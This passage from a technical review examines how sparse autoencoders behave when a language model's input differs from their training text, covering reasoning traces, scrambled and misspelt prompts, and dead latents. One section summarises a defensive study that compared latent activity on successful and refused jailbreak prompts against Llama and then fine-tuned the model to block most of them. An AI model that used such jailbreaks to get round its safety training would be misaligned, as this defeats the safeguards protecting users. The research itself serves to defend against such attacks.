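Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Length alone can affect an SAE's error. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position for middle-layer SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start of a sequence and rose steeply over the first few tokens. On the residual stream it kept rising and levelled off gradually. On attention output it was almost flat after 100 tokens, while on MLP output it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

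An SAE could therefore have a higher average error on long reasoning traces than on short web passages even if it handled both equally well at each position. These curves show raw error, not error as a share of the variance, so part of the rise may come from activation vectors that vary more later in a text. It is safest to compare both kinds of text over the same range of positions, such as tokens 500 to 1,000.

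### A collapse on exam questions

The most severe failure on a new task occurs in a model that reads both images and text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next 7B, which feeds the output of an image encoder into the language model Vicuna 7B. In Vicuna, a picture is represented as a sequence of image tokens alongside the text tokens.

They trained ReLU SAEs with about 32,000 latents on five layers, using 1.5 billion image and text tokens from ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million captioned images. On held-out captions, loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models. They then spliced the SAEs into the model while it answered questions from the MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA benchmarks. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced the activations at image tokens, but replacing them at all tokens reduced accuracy to near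 chance and left the model unable to give coherent responses.

Rajaram and colleagues think distribution shift is the likely cause. The SAEs were trained on captions with simple instructions, while the benchmarks use complex multiple-choice questions. The results fit this explanation, because the text changed more than the images did, and reconstructing the text caused the damage. But they didn't train an SAE on question-answering data, and the SAEs were also extremely sparse, with an average L0 of 5. Five latents per token might be enough to predict the next word of a caption but not to preserve which answer belongs to which option. Training SAEs on question-answering data at the same L0 would test the two explanations against each other.

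The small loss at image tokens is also weaker evidence of good reconstruction than it seems. In a separate experiment, the researchers set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's image descriptions. By then, the information had apparently moved into the text tokens, so even a bad reconstruction of the image tokens in later layers might have little effect.

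Educational web pages are far more varied than captions, and most SAEs trained on them allow many more than five active latents, so a collapse of this size on GSM8K would be surprising. Still, the experiment shows the risk of relying on loss recovered when it is measured on text like the SAE's training data, since that score showed no sign of the failure.

### Testing candidates for reasoning latents

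Researchers who apply SAEs to reasoning models usually want to find latents that represent reasoning itself. They compare activations on reasoning traces with activations on other text and keep the latents whose activations differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether latents found this way respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it, such as "wait" or "let us consider".

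For reasoning text they used s1K-1.1, which contains 1,000 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them into chunks of 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in every chunk. They then ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

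$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

The 100 latents with the highest $d$ became candidates, but even these were fairly weak detectors of reasoning. In one configuration on Gemma 3 4B, a typical candidate activated more strongly on a randomly chosen reasoning chunk than on a chunk of other text only about two times in three.

The researchers then used token injection. For each candidate latent, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text or adding a three-token phrase, and classified the latent by the strongest effect. An increase of $d \ge 0.8$ counted as strong, and a statistically significant increase of at least 0.2 counted as at least weak.

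The table shows six of the models and layers they tested. Each cell gives the share of candidates with at least a weak effect, and in brackets the share with a strong one.

| Language model, layer | SAE | s1K-1.1 | General Inquiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct, 22 | Gemma Scope 2 | 45% (23%) | 56% (33%) |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct, 22 | Gemma Scope 2 | 90% (63%) | 78% (47%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | trained on chats and reasoning traces | 77% (46%) | 59% (25%) |
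| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | Llama Scope | 83% (37%) | 67% (26%) |
| Gemma 2 9B, 21 | Gemma Scope | 46% (8%) | 43% (6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | Gemma Scope | 56% (2%) | 43% (1%) |

Gemma Scope 2 is the successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3 models. The study's main text doesn't specify what text Gemma Scope 2 was trained on. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1.

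Ma and colleagues report the effect in 45–90% of candidates across their 14 main configurations. Across all 22, the range is 43–96%. These figures include many small effects. The evidence that single words activate the candidates is strong for several Gemma 3 configurations but weak for Gemma 2, where inserting a few words rarely activated a candidate strongly. Some of the weak effects could be chance, because each latent's classification depends on the best of several methods.

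### Counterexamples written by a language model

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to try to refute the candidates that showed no effect from inserted words. Given examples of text that activated a latent, the model proposed a pattern the latent might respond to. It then wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern and paraphrased reasoning text to remove the pattern while keeping the argument. Non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it pushed the latent above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The procedure ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

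None of the 248 latents in the main experiment passed. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. Another 126 checks, on other models and with other ways of choosing candidates, gave the same result. Many latents fired on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", and others fired on the formal style of a textbook problem.

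A result of zero is less decisive than it sounds, because the criteria are strict. A latent fails if it responds partly to wording and partly to reasoning. It also fails if it represents a single kind of step, such as checking an earlier result, and a paraphrase can express that step without activating it. The same language model wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The Pile also contains mathematics and scientific papers, so some of the supposed non-reasoning text may include reasoning. A chunk of 64 tokens fits perhaps two or three steps, so a latent that depends on a longer argument might never become a candidate.

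The researchers also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, it fell for two latents and stayed the same for the third. Each intervention added twice the latent's maximum activation, which may have been enough to disrupt the model whatever the latent represents, so the results are weak evidence about what these latents mean.

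### Why sparsity favours a recurring word

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might represent a word associated with reasoning better than reasoning itself. In their model, the activation vector for a reasoning step has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for a cue that recurs in every trace, such as the word "wait". The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ stands for everything that differs between pieces of reasoning. It spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, and its expected squared length is 1.

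The dictionary in this model is perfect, with one latent for every direction. The SAE's latent activations $z_i$ minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cut is 0.25, and the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the varying part covers 10 directions, its components have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and the activations that remain after the cut contain about 24% of its squared length. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, most components fall below the cut, and about 0.2% of the squared length remains. For a TopK SAE with a fixed $k$, the share that remains also shrinks towards zero as the number of directions grows.

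The varying part may still matter to the language model. It disappears because it consists of many small components, and encoding any one of them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The researchers use this simplified model to motivate their experiments, not to describe real training, and actual reasoning steps surely have more structure than random vectors. But it does show one way to lose information even when the dictionary already has every direction it needs, so adding more reasoning text to the training data would not fix the loss.

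### A missing latent or a missing feature

The falsification study doesn't show whether an SAE lacks a latent for reasoning or the language model lacks such a feature. Ma and colleagues start from existing latents and test what activates them. Every candidate would fail these tests if the model had no clear direction for reasoning, but also if it had one that the SAE had failed to learn. They therefore leave open that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that the model could represent it in a nonlinear way.

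Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by training a linear probe on the full activation vectors to distinguish reasoning from other text, then testing it on new counterexamples of the kind Gemini wrote. If the probe still worked, the model would represent the information linearly, and its absence from single latents would be due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues saw this pattern with harmful requests, which a probe detected better than latents did. If the probe also failed, the model might have no general feature for reasoning, or at least no linear one at that layer.

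Researchers would also need a second SAE, trained on the same model but with reasoning traces, to find out whether the training text is responsible. If a latent passed the tests in the second SAE but had no counterpart in the web-trained one, the web-trained dictionary would have a gap. If the probe worked but neither SAE had such a latent, the more likely cause would be sparsity or a distributed representation.

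The experiments include a partial version of this test. The training text for the R1-Distill-Llama-8B SAE included OpenThoughts-114K, a large set of reasoning traces, while the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B came from Llama Scope, a general-purpose collection. None of the 40 latents analysed in the first SAE met the criteria, nor did any of the 37 in the second. Inserted words also affected similar shares of candidates in both. Training on reasoning traces was evidently not enough to produce a latent that met the criteria. However, the language models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the training text contributed.

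### SAEs trained on reasoning traces

Several groups now train SAEs directly on the text they want to study. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses all of OpenThoughts-114K, in which R1 works through problems in mathematics, science and code.

| SAE | Language model | Training text of the SAE | Latents |
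| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, "Thinking" | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepMath-103K with reasoning, 108 million tokens | 65,536 |
| Cheng and colleagues, "NoThinking" | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepMath-103K without reasoning, 65 million tokens | 65,536 |
| *From Outcome to Representation* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | OpenThoughts-114K | 24,576 |
| *From Outcome to Representation* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenThoughts-114K | 65,536 |
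| Used by Ma and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenThoughts-114K | 65,536 |

A comparison is hard to interpret when the text and the SAE change together, as they did in an experiment by Cheng and colleagues. They had one model solve the same problems in two modes. In the "Thinking" mode it wrote out its reasoning first, and in the "NoThinking" mode they left the reasoning section empty, so it went straight to the solution. They trained a separate TopK SAE on each mode and compared the 20 latents with the highest total activation.

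With reasoning, these latents had a lower average activation (about 9.0 against 11.7) but a higher maximum (75 against 60). On easy problems, the leading latent accounted for 82 of the 100 tokens with the strongest activations when the model reasoned, and 37 when it did not. On hard problems, the leading latent accounted for all 100 in both cases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning relies on a small, stable set of strongly activating features, while direct answers draw on a broader set that adapts to the difficulty.

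Part of this contrast may come from the two SAEs, which were trained on different texts and with different numbers of tokens, batch sizes and passes through the data. Even SAEs that differ only in their random seed can divide the same activations differently. Running both SAEs on both kinds of output would show whether the difference lies in the model. If the "Thinking" SAE also showed a few intense latents on direct answers, the pattern would come from its dictionary rather than from the model.

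The meaning of the dominant latent is also uncertain. Its activation hardly varied with difficulty, averaging 75.2 on easy problems and 73.9 on hard ones, so it may represent something common to all the text. When the researchers suppressed the three most active latents one at a time during the reasoning phase, the model's LaTeX and the formatting of its final answers got worse. Suppressing one of them also made the reasoning longer and more repetitive. But suppressing such a strong latent changes the activation vector a lot, so the damage alone doesn't show that the latent represents reasoning.

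Training on the right text doesn't remove the reconstruction error either. *From Outcome to Representation* cites earlier work that traces a model's behaviour with the error as a separate component, because the latents alone don't fully explain that behaviour. The error component would probably be larger if an SAE trained on web text were used to analyse code, and part of the explanation would then lie in a vector that nobody can label.

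In a matched test like the one with the Pile and chat data, researchers would train two SAEs on the same reasoning model, one using FineWeb-Edu and the other using OpenThoughts-114K. They would score both on held-out traces and report separate scores for the problem, the reasoning and the final answer. The FineWeb-Edu SAE should do best on the wording of school-level problems, which resembles its training text. It should do worse on the markers around the reasoning section, on dense notation and perhaps on the frequent self-corrections.

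On a Qwen model, explained variance, the usual score, would be a poor measure for this test because the dominant direction, PC1, can hide most of the error. Content FVU would avoid this problem, but only if PC1 were treated the same way in training both SAEs. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, the content error fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models tested. A difference in this preprocessing step could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the training text.

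## Altered, scrambled and adversarial prompts: how many features fire, and which

A prompt can also differ from an SAE's training text because someone has altered it, for example by shuffling its words, adding typos or putting an unrelated sentence in front. Three recent studies found that more latents fire on unusual input than on ordinary text, and they treat a high count as a warning that the input is unfamiliar to the language model. A fourth study examined which latents fire and found large changes that a count would miss.

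### Shuffled paragraphs

Of these experiments, only the word-shuffling test in *From Noise to Narrative*, by Suresh and colleagues, used SAEs trained on FineWeb-Edu. Each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers had its own ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on about 205 million tokens. Suresh and colleagues cut ordinary text into pieces of 30, 10, 6, 2 or 1 words and shuffled them. Shuffling smaller pieces destroys more of the grammar and the argument but leaves the vocabulary the same.

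| Layer | Explained variance, intact text | L0, intact text | L0, 30-word pieces | L0, 6-word pieces | L0, single words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 31.6 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
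| 7 | 0.79 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 65.5 | 67.9 | 80.5 | 102.6 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 49.1 | 53.1 | 71.7 | 100.5 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Shuffling barely changes the number of active latents in the first three layers, probably because these layers mostly represent the current word, which stays the same. Layer 9 gains the most active latents, 81 per token, and layer 11 has the largest relative increase, to 2.7 times its usual count. Shuffling the text in pieces of 30 words has little effect, raising the count by at most 8% and lowering it slightly in several layers.

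The counts for shuffled text come without matching figures for explained variance, so they don't show whether reconstruction got worse as well.

A similar test on images gives weaker support. Shuffling small patches of a picture raised L0 at layer 6 of a CLIP vision model by 4%, from 966 to 1,004. These SAEs are hardly sparse even on unshuffled pictures, because they activate more latents than the 768 entries of the vector they reconstruct.

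### Typing errors and jailbreaks

Much the same team later studied typing errors. For a controlled test in *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model on TinyStories, then used the same stories to train an L1-penalised SAE with 4,096 latents on each of its eight layers. GPT-4 wrote the stories, so they should contain practically no misspellings, and the model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text splits into tokens. With one wrong character in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired at layer 6.

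This count, unlike L0, is the number of different latents that fire at least once in a story, so a latent that fires at a single token counts as much as one that fires throughout.

The second test used Llama 3.1 8B with Goodfire's SAE for layer 19, which has 65,536 latents and was trained on chat logs from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Suresh and colleagues put typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. As the typos increased, more latents fired and accuracy fell. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. Oddly, raising the rate from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another six points, so some other difference between the clean and altered runs may have contributed to the initial drop.

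Llama's tokenizer also complicates the count. A typo often breaks a familiar word into several rarer tokens, which lengthens the prompt. If a latent fires at a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it fires at least once in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A latent with $p$ = 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of firing at least once in a prompt of 100 tokens and a 12.2% chance in one of 130. If the Llama figures also count latents over the whole prompt, 30 extra tokens would increase the number of such rare latents that fire by 28%, regardless of how the model processes the typos.

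The same study covers jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The researchers tried almost 10,000 of them on Llama and compared those that worked with those the model refused. Successful jailbreaks activated more latents at the last token of the prompt. Of the 100 latents most correlated with success, the average successful prompt activated 10.2 and the average unsuccessful one 5.3. Part of that second gap arises because the researchers chose these latents for their correlation with success. All the prompts were adversarial, so the comparison doesn't show how jailbreaks differ from ordinary requests.

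They then fine-tuned the model so that its latent activations on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for refused ones. About 90% of the successful jailbreaks in a held-out set stopped working, and MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that surplus latents had made the jailbreaks succeed. The target average includes whatever the model represents when it is about to refuse, so the fine-tuning may simply have strengthened refusal on this kind of prompt.

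A similar experiment with faulty speech transcripts raises the same doubt. Aligning the latents with those for clean text increased the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text. Most of the gain therefore does not seem to come from repairing an unfamiliar input.

### English, code and random tokens

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, compared inputs on a larger scale, with 2.24 million tokens each of English from the web corpus C4, code from GitHub, and random token sequences. They used existing SAEs for a middle layer of GPT-2 Small and of Gemma-2B, but don't say what text those SAEs were trained on. The table gives the mean number of active latents, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the maximum.

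| Input | GPT-2 Small, mean | GPT-2 Small, maximum | Gemma-2B, mean | Gemma-2B, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52.0 (17.7) | 165 | 60.3 (16.5) | 237 |
| Code | 60.0 (19.3) | 203 | 64.3 (22.6) | 382 |
| Random tokens | 78.9 (23.6) | 419 | 78.3 (93.7) | 3,840 |

Code activates 15% more latents than English in GPT-2 and 7% more in Gemma. (A figure caption in the paper contradicts the Gemma result, describing the count on code as lower than on English.) These differences are small compared with the variation within each kind of text. Cohen's $d$ between English and code is about 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.20 for Gemma, so a single count is weak evidence of whether the input is code or English. An average over a long passage would separate them better. Random tokens are easier to distinguish in GPT-2, with a $d$ of about 1.3.

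Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest a simple alarm for Gemma that goes off when more than 500 latents fire, and claim that it could catch every violation with almost no false alarms. The maximum of 237 on English supports the second half of that claim. The first half can hold only for extreme spikes. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of values that lie at least $a$ above the mean:

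$$P(k \ge \mu + a) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + a^2}$$

With $\mu$ = 78.3, $\sigma$ = 93.7 and $a$ = 421.7, the limit is 4.7%, so the alarm would not go off for at least 95% of the counts from random input. It might still work on whole passages if nearly every passage of random tokens contained a spike, but the mean and maximum don't show how the spikes are distributed across passages.

### From a higher count to its cause

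All three studies interpret a high count as a sign that the language model is activating concepts that don't belong to the input. TopK SAEs can't show a higher count because their L0 is fixed, so Suresh and colleagues left them out, along with BatchTopK SAEs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal apply a TopK step with $k$ = 64 in the theoretical part of their work, but for the table above they count the encoder's nonzero outputs before any TopK step. The number of *different* latents active over a whole prompt can change even in a TopK SAE, since different tokens may activate different latents.

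With a ReLU SAE, the number of active latents can rise even when the model represents no new concept. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the inputs to 24,576 latents follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 1. Then 0.135% of them are positive, so 33 latents fire. If unfamiliar text raises the standard deviation to 1.1 and changes nothing else, 0.32% are positive and 78 latents fire, so a 10% wider spread more than doubles L0. The encoder learned its offsets on ordinary text, and they suit only the spread of values that such text produces.

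In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh and colleagues tried to rule out artefacts of the SAE, but only for images. They trained SAEs on the activations that a CLIP vision model produces for 1.3 million images of random noise, so noise was within these SAEs' training distribution. They looked for natural photographs that activated the resulting latents. Many latents responded to one recognisable kind of object or scene, and adding the directions of some latents to the activations could change the model's label for an unrelated image. This is good evidence that the vision model itself processes noise along directions that have a meaning for real pictures, but it doesn't show how many of the 81 extra latents on shuffled text come from the language model and how many from a badly calibrated encoder.

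The typo experiment with the toy model controls the language model's training text well, but the SAE learned from the same stories. Typos are therefore new to both, and either could cause the extra latents. Suresh and colleagues report that their measures are stable across SAEs with different starting weights, which rules out an accident of one training run but not an error that every SAE trained on clean stories would share. This problem is slightly smaller in the Llama test, because real chat logs contain many misspellings and the SAE has probably learned from some of them.

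Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured how much splicing in the SAE changes the model's loss, a test that might have exposed a poor fit. The change was smaller on random tokens than on English (for Gemma, 0.14 bits against 0.50). They explain that the model predicts random tokens poorly with or without the SAE, so the SAE has no good predictions to damage. Loss therefore can't show how well the SAE fits such input, and FVU would be needed instead.

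Nobody seems to have run the more decisive test described earlier, which is to train a second SAE on the altered text and see whether the surplus remains.

### The count as an alarm

For detecting unusual prompts, the cause may not matter. An alarm is useful if it goes off on the right inputs, even if it responds to the SAE's limitations rather than the model's. In the typo study, Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error and latent activity in one number, which they call the energy score:

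$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training text, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ fires. The logarithm gives rare latents more weight, so a latent that fires on one in ten examples gets a weight of 2.2 and one that fires on one in a thousand gets 6.9. Because the formula multiplies this weight by the latent's activation, the score also rises when common latents fire more strongly.

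On the toy model, the mean score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7, or 8% higher, for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The score was almost uncorrelated with two standard measures of unusual input, the entropy of the model's predictions and the Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the training average, adjusted for how much each direction normally varies). This could mean that the score contains new information or that it is noisy.

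A fine-tuning experiment favours the first reading. The researchers sorted misspelt stories by energy score and fine-tuned the model on one tenth of them at a time. Fine-tuning on stories above the 70th percentile gave a final loss over 3% lower than fine-tuning on the bottom tenth. Selecting stories by energy score also worked better than using either of the other measures. The pattern was less regular at some other layers, where stories with medium scores were the most useful.

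The number of features that fire (L0) poorly predicts the model's mistakes on its own. Suresh and colleagues used L0 at layer 6 of CLIP to predict which photographs the model would mislabel. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.65 on natural images and 0.61 on shuffled ones.

For text, they used which latents were active instead of how many. A linear model based on the latents that an article activated in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B explained about 27% of the variation in the amount of made-up content in Gemma's summary. Switching off the ten most predictive latents lowered the average hallucination score from 0.91 to 0.72 in the quarter of articles with the highest scores. Any intervention that changes the summaries would probably produce some of this drop, because articles picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely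 the next time.

### Which latents change when the prompt is edited

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the latents that fire before and after an edit. They used 27 public SAEs on eight language models, from Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs all use ReLU or JumpReLU and come from several projects with different training texts. None of them are the FineWeb-Edu SAEs described earlier.

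GPT-5.4 wrote 1,000 short prompts, such as a sentence about Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert. Mei and Ma altered each prompt in six ways, with 15 versions of each. Two of the alterations put a sentence before the prompt. One adds an irrelevant statement, and the other tells the model to ignore some unrelated note. Two more wrap the prompt, one in an instruction and the other in a formatting label. The last two add punctuation or swap a word for a similar one, such as "Olivia" for "Maya".

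They always compared latents at the end of a phrase that was identical in every version. In the table, overlap is the number of latents active both before and after the change, divided by the number active in at least one of the two. The last column is their measure of how strong the recurring changes are, scaled so that the six values for each SAE average 1.

| Alteration | Overlap | Newly active, share of latents after | No longer active, share of latents before | Recurring change |
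| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.38 | 46% | 47% | 1.47 |
| Distracting sentence | 0.36 | 49% | 49% | 1.34 |
| Instruction around the prompt | 0.39 | 45% | 45% | 1.20 |
| Formatting label | 0.38 | 50% | 48% | 1.16 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 20% | 19% | 0.53 |
| Swapped word | 0.78 | 13% | 13% | 0.31 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence before an otherwise unchanged phrase replaces almost half of the latents active at that phrase. About as many latents start firing as stop, so L0, the number of active latents, would barely change. The overlap measure counts weakly and strongly firing latents equally, which may exaggerate the turnover.

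The measure in the last column depends less on weak latents. For each prompt and alteration, it starts with the latents whose activations change most and keeps those that change under at least four of five variants of the alteration, mostly in the same direction. The score is the average size of the change over the 20 strongest of these latents, or over all of them if there are fewer than 20. By this measure, added sentences and wrappers had a larger average effect than local edits in all 27 SAEs. On versions not used to select them, the selected latents changed in the expected direction in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool. Most of the change under added sentences and wrappers was a decrease in activation.

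A large turnover isn't necessarily an error. A language model that has just read about an office window may rightly represent that sentence while it reads about the concert. Mei and Ma found some direct evidence for this in Pythia-70M. When they stopped the model from attending to the added text, the response to irrelevant sentences fell to 5.5% of its original size, and the response to distracting ones to 9.6%. Most of the change in that model therefore comes from information in the added text. The phrase's later position in the prompt can account for little of it, because blocking attention doesn't change that position.

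They didn't run the same diagnostic on the larger models, and none of the alterations adds a sentence that belongs with the prompt. Adding one would show how much the set of active latents changes with ordinary context. Without that comparison, an overlap of 0.38 can't be taken as a sign of unfamiliar input. It does matter to anyone who records the latents for a bare question and expects to find the same ones when the question appears inside a chat template or a long document.

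### Whether a latent keeps its meaning

If a latent's meaning is stable, a classifier built on latents should keep working when the text changes. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They used only unaltered prompts for training, then applied the six alterations to the test prompts.

The classifiers still performed fairly well on altered prompts. AUROC was 0.94 for Gemma and 0.92 for Llama on unaltered prompts and stayed above 0.90 under every alteration, though between 4.2% and 9.5% of decisions changed. The amount of recurring change in the latents barely correlated with the classifier's loss of confidence in the right answer (0.12 for Gemma and −0.03 for Llama). In Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence moved the latents about twice as much as adding punctuation, but changed a similar share of decisions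 (7.5% and 7.1%). The effect on a classifier depends on which latents it uses and how close the original decision was.

These alterations leave the request intact. A harder test is covariate shift, in which a classifier has to answer the same question about texts from a different distribution than its training examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran eight such tests, comparing classifiers on SAE latents with ordinary probes on the full activation vector. The ordinary probes generalised better, even though a latent for the right concept should ignore incidental features of the training examples. This may be because the latents that best separate the training examples respond to something narrower than the concept, as the "reasoning" latents did when they fired on stock phrases.

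Results for a single concept are more mixed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and tested them on several datasets that pose the problem differently. Probes on the full vector beat the latents on the dataset used for selection. On the other datasets, some latents did little better than chance and others outperformed the probes, whose results also varied widely. A latent's accuracy on the selection dataset therefore did not reliably predict its accuracy on the others.

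## Dead latents and latents that new prompts do not use

Most latents of an SAE trained on web pages do not fire on a short Python exercise. Some never fire on web pages either, because they learned no useful feature during training. Others fire on content that the exercise lacks, such as recipes or court reports. A count that combines both kinds is a poor measure of how well the SAE suits code.

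A latent is dead if it hasn't fired over a long, stated window of training tokens. It is unused on an evaluation sample if it fires on the training text but not in that sample. Dead latents are a fault of training and leave the dictionary smaller than its nominal size, but an unused latent may be working correctly.

Dead latents can start firing when the text changes, because the window used to identify them covers only training text. A ReLU latent fires whenever its input is positive. If it has been dead since the start of training, its decoder direction may still be close to its random starting value, so firing would add an arbitrary vector to the reconstruction. A comparison between texts should therefore count the latents that start firing as well as those that stop.

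### Different windows and thresholds

Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* use the same window. In the latter paper, though, a latent that counts as alive on the pretraining documents could still never fire in the chats studied.

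Other papers use shorter windows. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, counts the latents that never fire on 5,000 held-out tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a window of 1 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which studies a weather-forecasting model, uses 5 million of the model's internal vectors.

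The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead suggests that latents may count as dead if they fire on fewer than 0.01% of inputs, though the threshold should depend on the setting. A latent that fires on one token in 20,000 falls below that threshold, but it fires about 500 times in 10 million tokens, so Templeton and colleagues would count it as alive.

How often a latent fires also depends on the corpus used to measure it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) trains SAEs on OpenWebText and measures how often their latents fire on C4. Both corpora are web text, and the study concerns latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, so the change of corpus probably has little effect on its results. The same change could greatly alter the measured firing rate of a rare latent.

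### How a short sample inflates the dead rate

By the calculation used earlier for misspelt prompts, a latent that fires on a share $p$ of tokens stays silent through $N$ independent tokens with probability

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table gives this probability for several firing rates and sample sizes.

| The latent fires at one token in | 5,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
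| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 61% | under 0.01% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 1 million | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10 million | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A latent that fires once in a million tokens would look dead in nine out of ten samples of 100,000 tokens, and in almost no sample of 10 million. If a latent does not fire on any of $N$ independent tokens, its firing rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. This bound is one in 33,000 for the smaller sample and one in 3.3 million for the larger.

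Coding benchmarks are very short by this standard. If a HumanEval problem and its solution average 200 tokens, the whole benchmark has about 33,000 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000, in Python as in other text, would have a 72% chance of never firing on the benchmark.

The share of a dictionary's latents that are silent depends heavily on how many tokens are tested. A hypothetical SAE could have no dead latents, with a quarter of its latents firing at one token in 1,000, a quarter at one in 10,000, a quarter at one in 100,000 and a quarter at one in a million. In that SAE, 64% of the latents would be silent on 5,000 tokens, 32% on 100,000, 9% on 1 million and practically none on 10 million.

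### Firings come in clusters

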